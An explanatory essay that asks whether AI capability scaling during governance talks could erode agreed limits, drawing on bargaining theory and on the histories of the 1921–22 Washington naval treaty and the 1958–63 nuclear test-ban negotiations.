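# Whether Continued Capability Scaling During Governance Negotiations Undermines Agreed Limits

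## How building during talks can change what is agreed

Arms control talks usually last for years, and the parties seldom stop producing what they are negotiating to limit. Nuclear powers discussed a test ban between series of tests, and Iran enriched uranium through two decades of negotiation over its enrichment. A build-up, as used here, is any such expansion during talks. It can prevent an agreement or result in one that limits very little, but it can also frighten or reassure the parties into signing.

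The question now applies to capability scaling, which means making AI systems more capable with more computing power, more data and better methods. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though this may be true only for well-specified tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

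### Why rivals keep building

If one party stops building when talks open and the talks fail, it has lost time that its rival spent building. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement, 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. To address this, the parties could agree to a standstill, in which no side expands during the talks, but they would have to negotiate that too. A standstill favors the side that is ahead because it preserves whatever lead exists when it starts. The side that is behind therefore has a reason to catch up before negotiating one.

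This can happen without bad faith. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, gave the standard account of how states that want only safety end up in competition. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and those states respond with steps of their own. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later assessment of Jervis's argument, connects this to his "spiral model", in which each side takes the other's precautions as evidence of hostility. The dilemma is milder where defence has the advantage over attack, and where an observer can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A build-up during talks is easiest to forgive when it consists of things that are useless for attack.

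Game theorists describe the resulting choice with the prisoner's dilemma. Two parties each decide whether to hold back or to build, and neither can bind the other. Each ranks the four possible outcomes in the same order:

1. it builds while the other holds back;
2. both hold back;
3. both build;
4. it holds back while the other builds.

Each party does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Jervis used the game to work out that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, exploiting others gains little, mutual restraint is worth a lot, mutual building does a lot of harm, and each side expects the other to cooperate. Technology can change these conditions during a negotiation. A weapon that looks close to decisive makes restraint harder because it increases both the temptation to build while the other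 party holds back and the fear of holding back while the other party builds.

The need for penalties depends on whether the parties really have these preferences. Some may prefer mutual restraint even to getting ahead, and build only because they doubt the other side will hold back. They are in a stag hunt, where good evidence that the rival has stopped is enough to make stopping worthwhile. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a party would still want to build even if it knew its rival had stopped, so the limit needs a penalty for building as well as a way to detect it.

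### What a build-up does to the bargain

Building during talks most directly affects what is agreed by changing a party's outside option, which is what it can expect if the talks fail. The better that option is, the more the party can demand. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models talks as a war of attrition in which the state that loses least from having no agreement holds out longest and tends to get the better terms. Neither side knows at the start which state that is, and they find out by waiting. A build-up shortens the standoff by showing how long one side is willing to wait.

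Suppose that A and B can share a gain of 100 if they reach a deal, and that each has an outside option worth 20 without one. The deal then creates a surplus of 60. If they divide this surplus equally, each receives 20 plus 30, or 50. Now suppose that A builds during the talks, which raises its outside option to 30 and lowers B's to 10. The surplus is still 60, but A now receives 60 and B receives 40. If B builds as well, the outside options return to 20 each and the split is even again, but both have paid for their programmes.

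| | Outside options (A / B) | Shares in the deal (A / B) | Left if building costs 10 | Left if building costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 20 / 20 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Only A builds | 30 / 10 | 60 / 40 | 50 / 40 | 55 / 40 |
| Both build | 20 / 20 | 50 / 50 | 40 / 40 | 45 / 45 |

If both parties build at a cost of 10 each, they each end with 40 instead of the 50 they could have had. At that cost, A gains nothing by building alone, since it spends 10 to raise its share by 10. At any lower cost, the parties face a prisoner's dilemma. The last column shows this for a cost of 5, where a party gets 55 if it builds alone, 50 if neither builds, 45 if both build and 40 if only the other builds. The temptation to build therefore depends on whether building raises a party's share by more than it costs. A party that can sell what it builds faces a lower net cost than a navy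 does, and perhaps none.

The example assumes that both parties know the outside options, divide the surplus equally, pay for their programmes whether or not they reach a deal, and keep any deal they sign. It also assumes that A's gain in bargaining power equals B's loss. If A's option rose to 30 while B's stayed at 20, the surplus would shrink to 50 and the split would be 55 to 45. If the two options added up to more than 100, no deal could satisfy both parties. The weakest assumption is probably that the build-up doesn't make failure to agree worse for the two parties combined. An arms race can make failure more dangerous for everyone. If both options fell to 10, each party would still get 50, but it would gain 40 from agreeing instead of 30. This is a reasonable argument for building during talks, and it explains why a build-up sometimes comes before a settlement and helps to cause it.

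A side can also use the same mechanism deliberately, by starting or continuing a programme as a bargaining chip to trade away for a concession. The chip has value only if the other side believes the builder would otherwise finish the programme, so the builder has to hire engineers and spend money. By the time an offer comes, the programme may have gained domestic supporters who never saw it as something to trade away.

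Other effects have little to do with bargaining strength. Negotiators often measure a limit from a baseline, which may be a date or a quantity, and building during talks can raise that baseline. If a state has 100 launchers when talks open and 160 when they close, a 20 per cent cut from the closing figure leaves it with 128, which is still more than it had at the start. A party that expects a percentage cut therefore has a reason to build beforehand.

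Building during talks can also make a ban impractical. Inspectors or satellites may be able to observe weapons tests but not tell what a finished weapon contains. A ban on testing would have stopped the weapon if it had been agreed before the tests. Once the tests are complete, the parties must either limit something they cannot observe or leave it out of the agreement. In such cases timing matters more than quantity, because ten tests that complete a new design can do more damage to a future limit than a hundred more copies of an old one.

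The other side may match the build-up, in which case the parties negotiate over larger forces on both sides, or it may conclude that the talks are a cover for delay and leave. Building can also win over domestic opponents of a deal. A legislature that fears a treaty would leave the country exposed may accept it if a new programme continues in a category the treaty permits. Ratification then depends on allowing an activity that the treaty might have limited. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a related warning against treating a state as one actor. In a model he sketches, both states would do better overall to settle, yet a ruling faction may choose to fight because victory improves its chances of staying in power. Similarly, the sponsors of an arms programme can gain from continuing it even when their country would do better with a limit.

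### Four ways to undermine a limit

A build-up during talks may leave the parties with no agreement. This is the easiest failure to notice, but its cause can be hard to identify because talks also fail for reasons unrelated to the build-up.

Building during talks can lead the parties to sign at a higher ceiling than they could have agreed when they first met. The effect is hard to judge, because a ceiling well above the opening stock may still prevent a much larger expansion. The fair comparison is with the level an earlier deal could plausibly have reached, which historians can usually only estimate.

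When a treaty omits the item that has come to matter most, its numbers still look respectable. The parties limit what they can count or no longer much want, and they can comply fully while shifting their competition to whatever the treaty leaves unrestricted. Anyone who tallies treaties signed and kept will count such a treaty as a success.

Fearon's 1998 article separates international cooperation into two problems. States first bargain over terms, then enforce them in what amounts to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When states care more about the future, they are more willing to keep a deal, since they would lose years of cooperation by cheating, but they also have more reason to hold out for good terms, because they will live with those terms for longer. A build-up during bargaining can undermine enforcement by leaving a party with a half-finished programme that it could complete quickly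 after signing, in breach of the agreement.

Such a rapid or secret advance past an agreed limit is a breakout. Its benefit depends on the response window, which is the time the other parties have to detect the breakout and respond before it becomes decisive. The last column of the table roughly illustrates why delay matters, if its figures are treated as yearly payoffs: 50 under mutual restraint, 55 for a party that builds undetected, and 45 for each party once the breakout is detected and both build from then on. If detection takes one year, restraint is the better choice for any party that values next year at least half as much as this one. If detection takes three years, the party must value each year at least about 79% as much as the one before. Slower detection makes the agreement harder to keep even though the yearly gain from cheating is the same.

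### Why a rising party cannot easily promise restraint

So far, each side's bargaining position has been treated as fixed. In practice, a party that is building expects to be stronger next year, and the other side expects this too. A promise not to exploit that advantage is hard to rely on, because no court or government above the parties can enforce it and the stronger party will later have a reason to break it. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

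*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models negotiations in which the agreement itself changes the balance of power. Two states divide a territory over many rounds. In each round, one demands a division, and the other either accepts it or goes to war, with odds that depend on how much land each held in the previous round. Conceding land therefore weakens a state in later rounds. Fearon shows that the weaker state still concedes rather than fights, so long as small transfers of land change the odds of winning only slightly. It gives up land in small steps, each just tolerable enough to be better than war. These steps lead to a stable division if extra land adds little to military strength, but if it adds a lot, the weaker state eventually loses nearly everything without a war.

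The result changes when a single concession can sharply shift the odds of winning a war. If the next strip of land contains a mountain pass or river crossing that transforms the military position, the state asked to give it up may prefer to fight, because its rival cannot credibly promise to stop there. For arms talks, this suggests that it matters whether a build-up is gradual or sudden, as well as how large it is. Steady, visible growth tends to lead the slower party to accept worse terms and higher ceilings, while the prospect of a sudden leap is more likely to end the talks.

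Powell shows that the same mechanism works whether the shift in power comes from a concession or from some other source, such as faster economic growth. His condition compares the shift with the bargaining surplus. Let M₁ and M₂ be what each party can lock in by acting alone, B the value of everything there is to divide now and later, and δ the weight the parties place on the next period relative to this one. Bargaining breaks down if

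δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side is the gain in strength that party 1 expects by the next period, and the right side is the surplus, which was 60 in the worked example. The reasoning is that party 1 must offer party 2 at least what party 2 could lock in now to keep it from acting. Party 1 can hand over everything available today, but it can credibly promise only the part of the future that it will not be able to take for itself later.

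Suppose the 100 in the worked example arrives in ten yearly instalments of 10, the parties do not discount the future, and each could secure 20 of the total by acting at once. If A's programme will let it secure 50 of the 90 that remain after the first year, A can credibly offer B the first year's 10 and the 40 it cannot secure from the rest. B accepts, since 50 is more than 20. If the programme will let A secure 85 of the 90, the most A can credibly offer is 15. A may sincerely promise more, but B has no reason to rely on that promise, so B does better to act now.

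The less destructive the alternative to a bargain is, the smaller the leap needed to wreck it. In Powell's model of preventive war, where fighting destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, sufficiently patient states go to war if one side's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). A rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, but no rise is large enough if it would destroy half. In talks on a limit, the alternative to signing is more often a walkout or a crash programme, and seldom war. Either does less damage in the short run, so a smaller leap may be enough. These are models of war over territory, so they indicate the direction of the effect in arms talks better than its size.

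A coming shift in power may not prevent agreement if the parties can negotiate over the shift itself. The rising side could make its promise believable by cancelling or slowing its programme. Arms limits attempt this, and a standstill does it before the main terms are ready. Such measures work to the extent that the other side can check compliance. A party can scrap a battleship in front of witnesses, but a laboratory cannot easily show that it has stopped work on an idea. Secrecy thus adds an information problem to the commitment problem. Powell notes that a state unsure of its rival's strength faces a trade-off, because a more generous offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves the state with less, so the best offer usually carries some risk of refusal. Inspection reduces that risk, although it can also expose the party being inspected.

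An account of any such negotiation therefore has to cover four things. The first is what grew between the first meeting and the signing, and whether it grew in numbers or in kind. The second is whether the other side could see that growth early enough to respond. The third is what a party would have gained by attempting a breakout. The fourth is how the limits in the text compared with what the parties had come to fear most by the time they signed.

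## The Washington naval conference of 1921–22, which opened with a halt

After the First World War, the three leading naval powers, the United States, Britain and Japan, all planned larger fleets. They measured naval strength mainly in capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster battle cruisers. In November 1921 they met with France and Italy in Washington to limit these ships.

The American programme was the largest. Congress had authorised 16 capital ships in 1916. By the autumn of 1921 the shipyards had finished one, and the other 15 were between 4 and 86 per cent complete, according to the historian Thomas Buckley in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, eds., 1994). Japan had an "eight-eight" plan for eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. It had launched the battleship Mutsu, was building four more ships and had gathered material for another two. Britain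 had authorised four ships but not begun them, according to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020).

Britain was behind partly because it had already tried restraint. When the war ended, it cancelled three capital ships under construction, hoping that the Americans would slow down too. John Maurer's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer describes how the American programme went ahead regardless. In the winter of 1920–21, the British government reluctantly concluded that it would have to compete.

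### Hughes's proposal

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, presided over the conference and surprised the delegates on the first day, 12 November 1921. He proposed that the three powers abandon all their capital-ship programmes, build no capital ships for at least ten years and scrap certain older ships. The proposal, printed with the opening speeches in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, named the ships and gave their tonnage.

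| | New ships to give up | Tonnage when complete | Older ships to scrap | Tonnage | Ships left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 15 | 227,740 | 18 |
| Britain | 4, none begun | 172,000 | 19 | 411,375 | 22 |
| Japan | 7, two not begun | 289,100 | 10 | 159,828 | 10 |

Japan would also drop eight ships that existed only as plans. *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921), an Associated Press report of the session, gave the total as 66 ships of 1,878,043 tons. The tonnage includes the four British ships not yet begun, but the count of 66 does not. About 57 per cent of the tonnage was in new ships that were not yet in service.

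Each fleet would have a tonnage ceiling once replacement building resumed. The Spectator (1921) reported ceilings of 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. Hughes justified the ratio by existing strength, including the work already done on unfinished ships.

Hughes's proposal removed most of the reward for building during the talks, because its baseline date had already passed when the other delegations heard of it. For cruisers and submarines, it counted only keels laid by 11 November, the day before the speech. A government that kept building through the winter would be paying for ships it then had to scrap. It would be slightly better off if the talks failed, because its ships would be nearer completion, but the conference lasted less than three months and a capital ship took years to build.

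The delegations had prepared for a different negotiation. The US Navy's General Board, its senior advisory body, insisted on completing the 1916 programme. The British expected to build between eight and twelve new ships, and the Japanese navy had considered reducing its plan from 16 ships to 14 or 12. Maurer thinks these expectations made a "managed build-up" much more likely than deep cuts. Buckley reports that if all three powers had completed their programmes, the ratio of their capital-ship tonnage in 1928 would have been about 10 for the United States, 11 for Britain and 9 for Japan.

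Timing also mattered. Maurer estimates that after another year of work, seven more American ships would have been over half finished, and that the three most advanced battleships could have been ready within 18 months. He doubts that the political will to scrap them would have survived. This is speculation, but the dispute over the Mutsu supports it.

### What the Mutsu cost

Hughes had listed the Mutsu as unfinished, but Japan maintained that it was complete and refused to give it up. According to Maurer, the Japanese had hurried to finish it so that the conference would face an accomplished fact. Public donations had paid for part of the ship, and Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo, cited strong public feeling about it at home.

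Hughes was more concerned about the ship's quality than its tonnage. According to *Smaller Navies*, a press report of December 1921, he explained that Japan would now have two ships of the latest design, built after the battle of Jutland in 1916. The United States would therefore complete two ships that were about 90 per cent finished, the Colorado and the Washington, and scrap two older ones. (It later completed the West Virginia in place of the Washington.) Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, protested that Britain had no comparable ships, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. Britain then obtained the right to build two new ones.

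The final ceilings are in the treaty text, which the State Department published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of its Foreign Relations of the United States series.

| | Proposed ceiling (tons) | Treaty ceiling (tons) | Exchange over the Mutsu |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,000 | 525,000 | completes 2 ships, scraps 2 older ones |
| Britain | 500,000 | 525,000 | builds 2 ships, scraps 4 older ones |
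| Japan | 300,000 | 315,000 | keeps the Mutsu, scraps the older Settsu |

The three ceilings rose by 65,000 tons in all, or 5 per cent, which was almost twice the Mutsu's 33,800 tons. Five modern battleships entered fleets that Hughes had meant to freeze: the Mutsu, two American ships and two British ones. Britain's total tonnage fell from 580,450 to 558,950 because it gave up four old ships for two new ones, but its navy got modern ships that the government had been prepared to do without. Maurer writes that Japan's stand did more to bring this about than the lobbying of Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy.

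The Americans had offered to scrap ships that were 90 per cent complete, while nobody asked Japan to scrap the Nagato, the Mutsu's finished sister ship. Because the rule treated finished and unfinished ships so differently, the last stage of work on a ship mattered far more than the earlier stages. Hughes's baseline, like the base years in later environmental treaties, left room for argument about what had existed on the chosen date. The harm was still modest. The 5:5:3 ratio survived, and keeping the Mutsu probably helped Kato defend the ratio at home, where many of his officers hated it.

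### The ratio and the intercepted telegrams

The Japanese navy wanted 70 per cent of American strength instead of 60. Sadao Asada explains in Goldstein and Maurer that its planners assumed an attacking fleet crossing the Pacific would need at least one and a half times the defender's strength. The Americans would fall short of that against a Japanese fleet at 70 per cent, with 1.43 times its strength, but would exceed it at 60 per cent, with 1.67 times. In 1920 Tokyo had obtained a confidential American war plan, from which its naval staff concluded that the US Navy also thought it needed a superiority of three to two. Both navies therefore had reason to believe that the difference between 60 and 70 per cent could decide a war.

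Kato accepted 60 per cent over the fierce objections of his chief naval expert, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji. In exchange, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without stronger bases there, an American fleet would have found it harder to use its numerical advantage near Japan.

American code-breakers knew in advance that Japan might settle on these terms. Herbert Yardley ran their office, known as the Black Chamber, and described its work in his 1931 memoir, *The American Black Chamber*. His staff read a telegram of 28 November 1921 in which Tokyo told its delegates to try for 65 per cent and, if that failed, accept 60 per cent with a guarantee about Pacific fortifications. Hughes therefore did not have to discover Japan's limit by waiting, as the parties in Fearon's model do, and could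 hold out for 60 per cent with little fear that Japan would walk out.

The telegrams probably helped the Americans get their ratio, but they do not explain why Japan wanted an agreement. According to Asada, as soon as Kato heard Hughes's proposal, he decided that Japan had to accept it. Japan also obtained the freeze on fortifications that its instructions had called for.

### Was the unfinished American fleet leverage?

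Historians disagree about how much the American programme contributed to the deal. There is good evidence that the other powers feared it. Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy* cites a telegram in which the British foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, worried that failure in Washington would force Britain into an arms race. Japan was under greater financial strain. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), published by Teaching American History, put Japanese naval spending at nearly half of national revenue, compared with less than a tenth of federal revenue in the United States. Kato had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan could not keep up with the Americans.

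The objection is that the Americans might never have finished the ships. Buckley reports that some in President Harding's administration seriously doubted Congress would fund them. The analyst Bruce Berkowitz, whose argument Maurer disputes, suggests that the treaty may have been irrelevant because domestic politics would have prevented a battleship race anyway. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* emphasises that Japan gained security at sea without paying for a new generation of capital ships. On this view, all three powers were looking for a way out, and none had to force the others.

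The American threat to finish the ships was partly a bluff, but calling it would have been risky. Its leverage depended on what London and Tokyo expected, and Beatty expected the Americans to finish. He told a British defence committee in December 1920 that even a well-meaning American administration could hardly stop work on ships already begun. A refusal would also have made the threat more credible, because Harding could have used it to win over Congress. A month before the conference, Harding told a journalist that if the other powers refused and it came to a race, the United States would "go to it".

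Further building would not necessarily have produced a better deal. Buckley considers what might have happened if the Americans had completed their programme and called a conference in about 1926. They might have had a stronger bargaining position, but he doubts that many people would have supported building an expensive fleet in order to scrap it. Britain and Japan would probably have been building in the meantime too. The unfinished ships were useful in 1921 because Hughes offered to give them up while doing so was still affordable, and only if the others did the same. Britain had stopped alone in 1918 without such a condition and received nothing in return.

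### Limits without inspectors

The treaty of 6 February 1922 has no inspection clause. The parties promised to tell one another when they authorised, began and completed a replacement ship, and to report its displacement and main dimensions. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

This was enough for capital ships because they were few, large and slow to build. More than five years after Congress authorised the 1916 programme, only one of its 16 ships was complete, though wartime priorities explain some of the delay. A government trying to exceed the limits would have had to hide such a large hull in a shipyard for years, and its rivals could have begun to respond at the first reliable report. The parties could also see whether a ship had been disposed of, because the treaty required its owner to sink it, break it up or convert it into a target.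 Owners had 18 months to finish this work on the first group of ships. A party had to give two years' notice before leaving the treaty.

Changes inside a ship were harder to check. The treaty allowed limited improvements to old battleships to protect them against aircraft and submarines. The Americans and Japanese used this provision extensively, and by the early 1930s many American officers thought their battle fleet was better than Britain's. British policymakers complained that the American work had broken the rules.

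### Cruisers and the London conference of 1930

Hughes had also wanted ceilings for smaller warships. France was unhappy with its low allowance of capital ships and accepted it only on condition that the total numbers of cruisers, destroyers and submarines were not limited. Buckley thinks that if France had not blocked those limits, Britain probably would have, because it wanted more cruisers. The treaty therefore capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and its guns at eight inches, but let each navy build as many as it liked.

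Competition moved to the types of ship whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Japan and France built cruisers and submarines to make up for their smaller battle fleets, and the treaty's limit on the size of each cruiser encouraged navies to build large ones. The ceilings for aircraft carriers also rose during the talks, from 80,000 tons to 135,000 for the United States and Britain and from 48,000 to 81,000 for Japan. Each party could convert two hulls that it would otherwise have scrapped. The United States turned two unfinished battle cruisers into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga, so some of its earlier construction survived the treaty.

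Berkowitz compares the treaty to price controls that hold down a price without removing the causes of inflation. Maurer accepts that the competition shifted from battleships to cruisers but argues that the cruiser race was much cheaper and less provocative. The ship designs support his argument, since Britain had planned capital ships of 48,000 tons, nearly five times the size of the largest cruiser the treaty permitted.

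A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. The two countries settled the dispute at London in 1930, after President Hoover and Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald intervened personally, and joined Japan in adopting ceilings for all the smaller classes. The London treaty's figures are only roughly comparable to those Hughes had proposed, because the two documents defined tonnage and exempt ships somewhat differently.

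| | Cruisers and destroyers, 1921 proposal | Cruisers and destroyers, 1930 treaty | Submarines, 1921 proposal | Submarines, 1930 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 450,000 | 473,500 | 90,000 | 52,700 |
| Britain | 450,000 | 489,000 | 90,000 | 52,700 |
| Japan | 270,000 | 314,350 | 54,000 | 52,700 |

More than eight years without a limit had raised the surface ceilings above Hughes's proposal by 5 per cent for the United States, 9 per cent for Britain and 16 per cent for Japan. The submarine ceilings were lower than he had proposed, and Japan won equality in that class. Japan's allowance for cruisers and destroyers rose from 60 to about 66 per cent of the American one. The delay thus had little effect on the total size of the limits, but Japan got better terms.

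France and Italy stayed out of these ceilings because they could not settle their own naval rivalry. Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, had to override his naval staff to sign, and Japanese support for the system weakened after the army conquered Manchuria in 1931. *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* reports that early in 1934 the foreign minister, Hirota, told parliament he doubted that limiting navies by ratio was rational. That December, Japan gave notice that it would terminate the Washington treaty, and the treaty's limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

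## Nuclear test bans negotiated between series of tests, 1958–1996

The Washington treaty needed no inspectors because battleships were so hard to hide. A nuclear explosion in the open air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but a small one deep underground may be hard to tell from an earthquake. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated over a test ban from 1958 to 1963, and tested heavily before the talks and again midway through them. The talks ended with a treaty that did not ban underground tests. A second negotiation, from 1994 to 1996, produced a ban on all nuclear explosions while France and China completed their last tests.

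### The rush before the moratorium

Testing became a public issue in 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and one of its crew died. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. It had finished an extensive series of tests nine days earlier, and the United States was due to start one within weeks. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that President Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a gimmick.

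On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower proposed that talks open on 31 October and offered to suspend US testing for a year from that day if the other nuclear powers stopped too. All three powers used the ten weeks before the talks to test. The United States fired 37 shots in Nevada in the Hardtack II series, and the Federation of American Scientists wrote that October of "almost daily" Soviet and American blasts. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped as well.

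The yearly totals below come from the Arms Control Association.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 2 |

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested about twice as often in 1958 as in 1957. Eisenhower had announced in advance when the testing moratorium would begin, which left time to carry out more tests first. Hughes had avoided this problem at the 1921 naval talks by using a baseline date that had already passed. Tests were also easier to rush than battleships because they take far less time to prepare than a battleship takes to build.

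Some of Eisenhower's advisers wanted a ban because the United States was ahead. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr and Montford, 2003), a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe predicted in March 1958 that American weapons would be better than Soviet ones in nearly every weight class by the end of the year. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, preferred to keep testing.

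### What seismometers could detect

Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out how to monitor a test ban. They agreed that instruments could detect tests in the air and the sea from sound waves, radio waves and debris. Underground tests were harder to identify because, although a seismometer might record the shock, earthquakes of similar size happen every day. The system therefore also had to distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

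The experts had one method they all accepted. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so the first movement at every distant station should be upward, while an earthquake should cause a downward movement at some of them. They had only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion to learn from, an American test of 1.7 kilotons in 1957. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

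The number of stations needed depended on the smallest explosion the system had to detect. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 per cent of events of one kiloton and above, which the Soviets would not accept. The experts settled on a British compromise of about 170, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of underground events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, between 20 and 100 a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reported that each visit would require searching 40 to 80 square miles.

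The experts did not settle who would order an inspection. The Western delegations wanted every unidentified event to trigger one, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

### How the last American tests damaged confidence

Hardtack II included several underground explosions, and in January 1959 the American negotiators told the Soviets that the new data had lowered their estimate of the Geneva system's performance, which would reach 90 per cent only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, and that 100 to 500 of them would occur in the Soviet Union and China.

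These estimates rested on two explosions that had produced usable signals. From them the Americans derived a formula linking an explosion's yield in kilotons, Y, to its seismic magnitude, m:

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y.

If a formula relating seismic magnitude to yield makes explosions look weaker than they are, monitors have to look for them among smaller earthquakes, which are far more common. Later measurements showed that this had happened. Richards and Zavales list the formulas that seismologists eventually derived for the main American and Soviet test sites, and each gives a different yield for an explosion of magnitude 4.75.

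| | Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| American estimate, about 1960 | 3.9 + 0.67 log₁₀ Y | about 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, published 1981 | 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y | about 10 kilotons |
| East Kazakhstan, published 1992 | 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y | about 2.5 kilotons |

Romney also assumed that about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occurred each year, but later counts found about 7,500. Richards and Zavales conclude that the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that monitors could not have distinguished from a five-kiloton explosion was approximately zero.

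The Soviets disputed the data, at first weakly arguing that the Americans had used the wrong model of seismometer. They also argued that the Americans should have left out stations between 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. According to Burr and Montford, even Air Force scientists doubted the earthquake estimates, but the work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error. The moratorium probably prolonged the mistake by stopping the underground nuclear explosions that could have corrected the formula. In December 1961, after testing had resumed, a three-kiloton American test in salt produced stronger signals than one of the five-kiloton explosions of 1958.

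A second doubt came from a theoretical calculation by Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force. He found that if a bomb was set off in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of being crushed, and the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker. An official panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely. Eisenhower's science adviser nevertheless told him in July 1959 that a 100-kiloton test could look like a half-kiloton one, and Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

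Digging the hole would have been hard. One estimate given to American officials was that a ten-kiloton explosion needed a cavity of about a million cubic metres. The Americans later planned a cavity for a shot of only a tenth of a kiloton, and by 1965 they had spent more than $3.2 million without starting to build it. The theory outraged the Soviet delegation, which asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to cheat.

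### Twenty inspections or three

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban all tests except underground ones below seismic magnitude 4.75. The Soviet Union accepted this threshold in March, provided that the parties also stopped the smaller tests while they studied how to detect them. Eisenhower was willing to stop them for a year. The parties planned to settle the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May, but the summit collapsed after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane. In July the Soviets offered three inspections a year on their territory, while the West wanted 20.

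The table combines figures from Burr and Montford, Richards and Zavales, and a chronology in TIME.

| | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | every unidentified event | case by case, with a veto |
| Summer 1960 | 20 a year | 3 |
| Mid-1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| End of 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The United States originally based the number of inspections it wanted on sampling. Inspectors would visit roughly a fifth of the unidentified events above the threshold, and a government planning to cheat could not know which fifth. By 1962, better data had lowered the expected number of such events in the Soviet Union to between 10 and 15 a year. A fifth of that is two or three, the number of inspections the Soviets had offered. The comparison is a little unfair to the Americans, because by then they had dropped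 the threshold and wanted to cover smaller events too, but it still suggests that the gap between the two sides had become more political than technical.

Neither side could easily compromise on inspections. Khrushchev thought that inspectors would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. He had some grounds for suspicion, since Eisenhower had spoken of the value of getting "qualified observers" into the country. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, where conservatives wanted strict controls, but he privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five inspections a year. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reported a complete impasse in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, and saw no evidence that the Soviets would accept five or six. In March 1963, Khrushchev told the British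 ambassador that he "would add not a single one". *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report from April, described a further Western offer of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

### The Soviet breakout of 1961

The moratorium had collapsed long before this. On 31 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it set off the first bomb the next day. It conducted 59 tests that year, including one of at least 50 megatons, the largest nuclear explosion ever. Richards and Zavales write that the Soviets had obviously been preparing the series for some time. Another panel led by Bethe studied the results and found that the Soviets had greatly increased the power of their weapons relative to weight, and had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. The three powers had agreed to stop explosions,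 but design work and test preparation continued in secret.

The American laboratories were badly prepared. Officials had not let them buy cable, in case the purchase looked like a plan to break the moratorium. The laboratories carried out an underground test of 2.6 kilotons on 15 September, but did not test in the atmosphere again until late April 1962. That delay could have mattered if the Soviet tests had produced a decisive advance. But American and British experts concluded in December 1961 that the United States still had the overall advantage, though it might lose that advantage in two or three years if it did not test in the atmosphere. The United States therefore had enough time to respond, and it caught up on the number of tests within a year.

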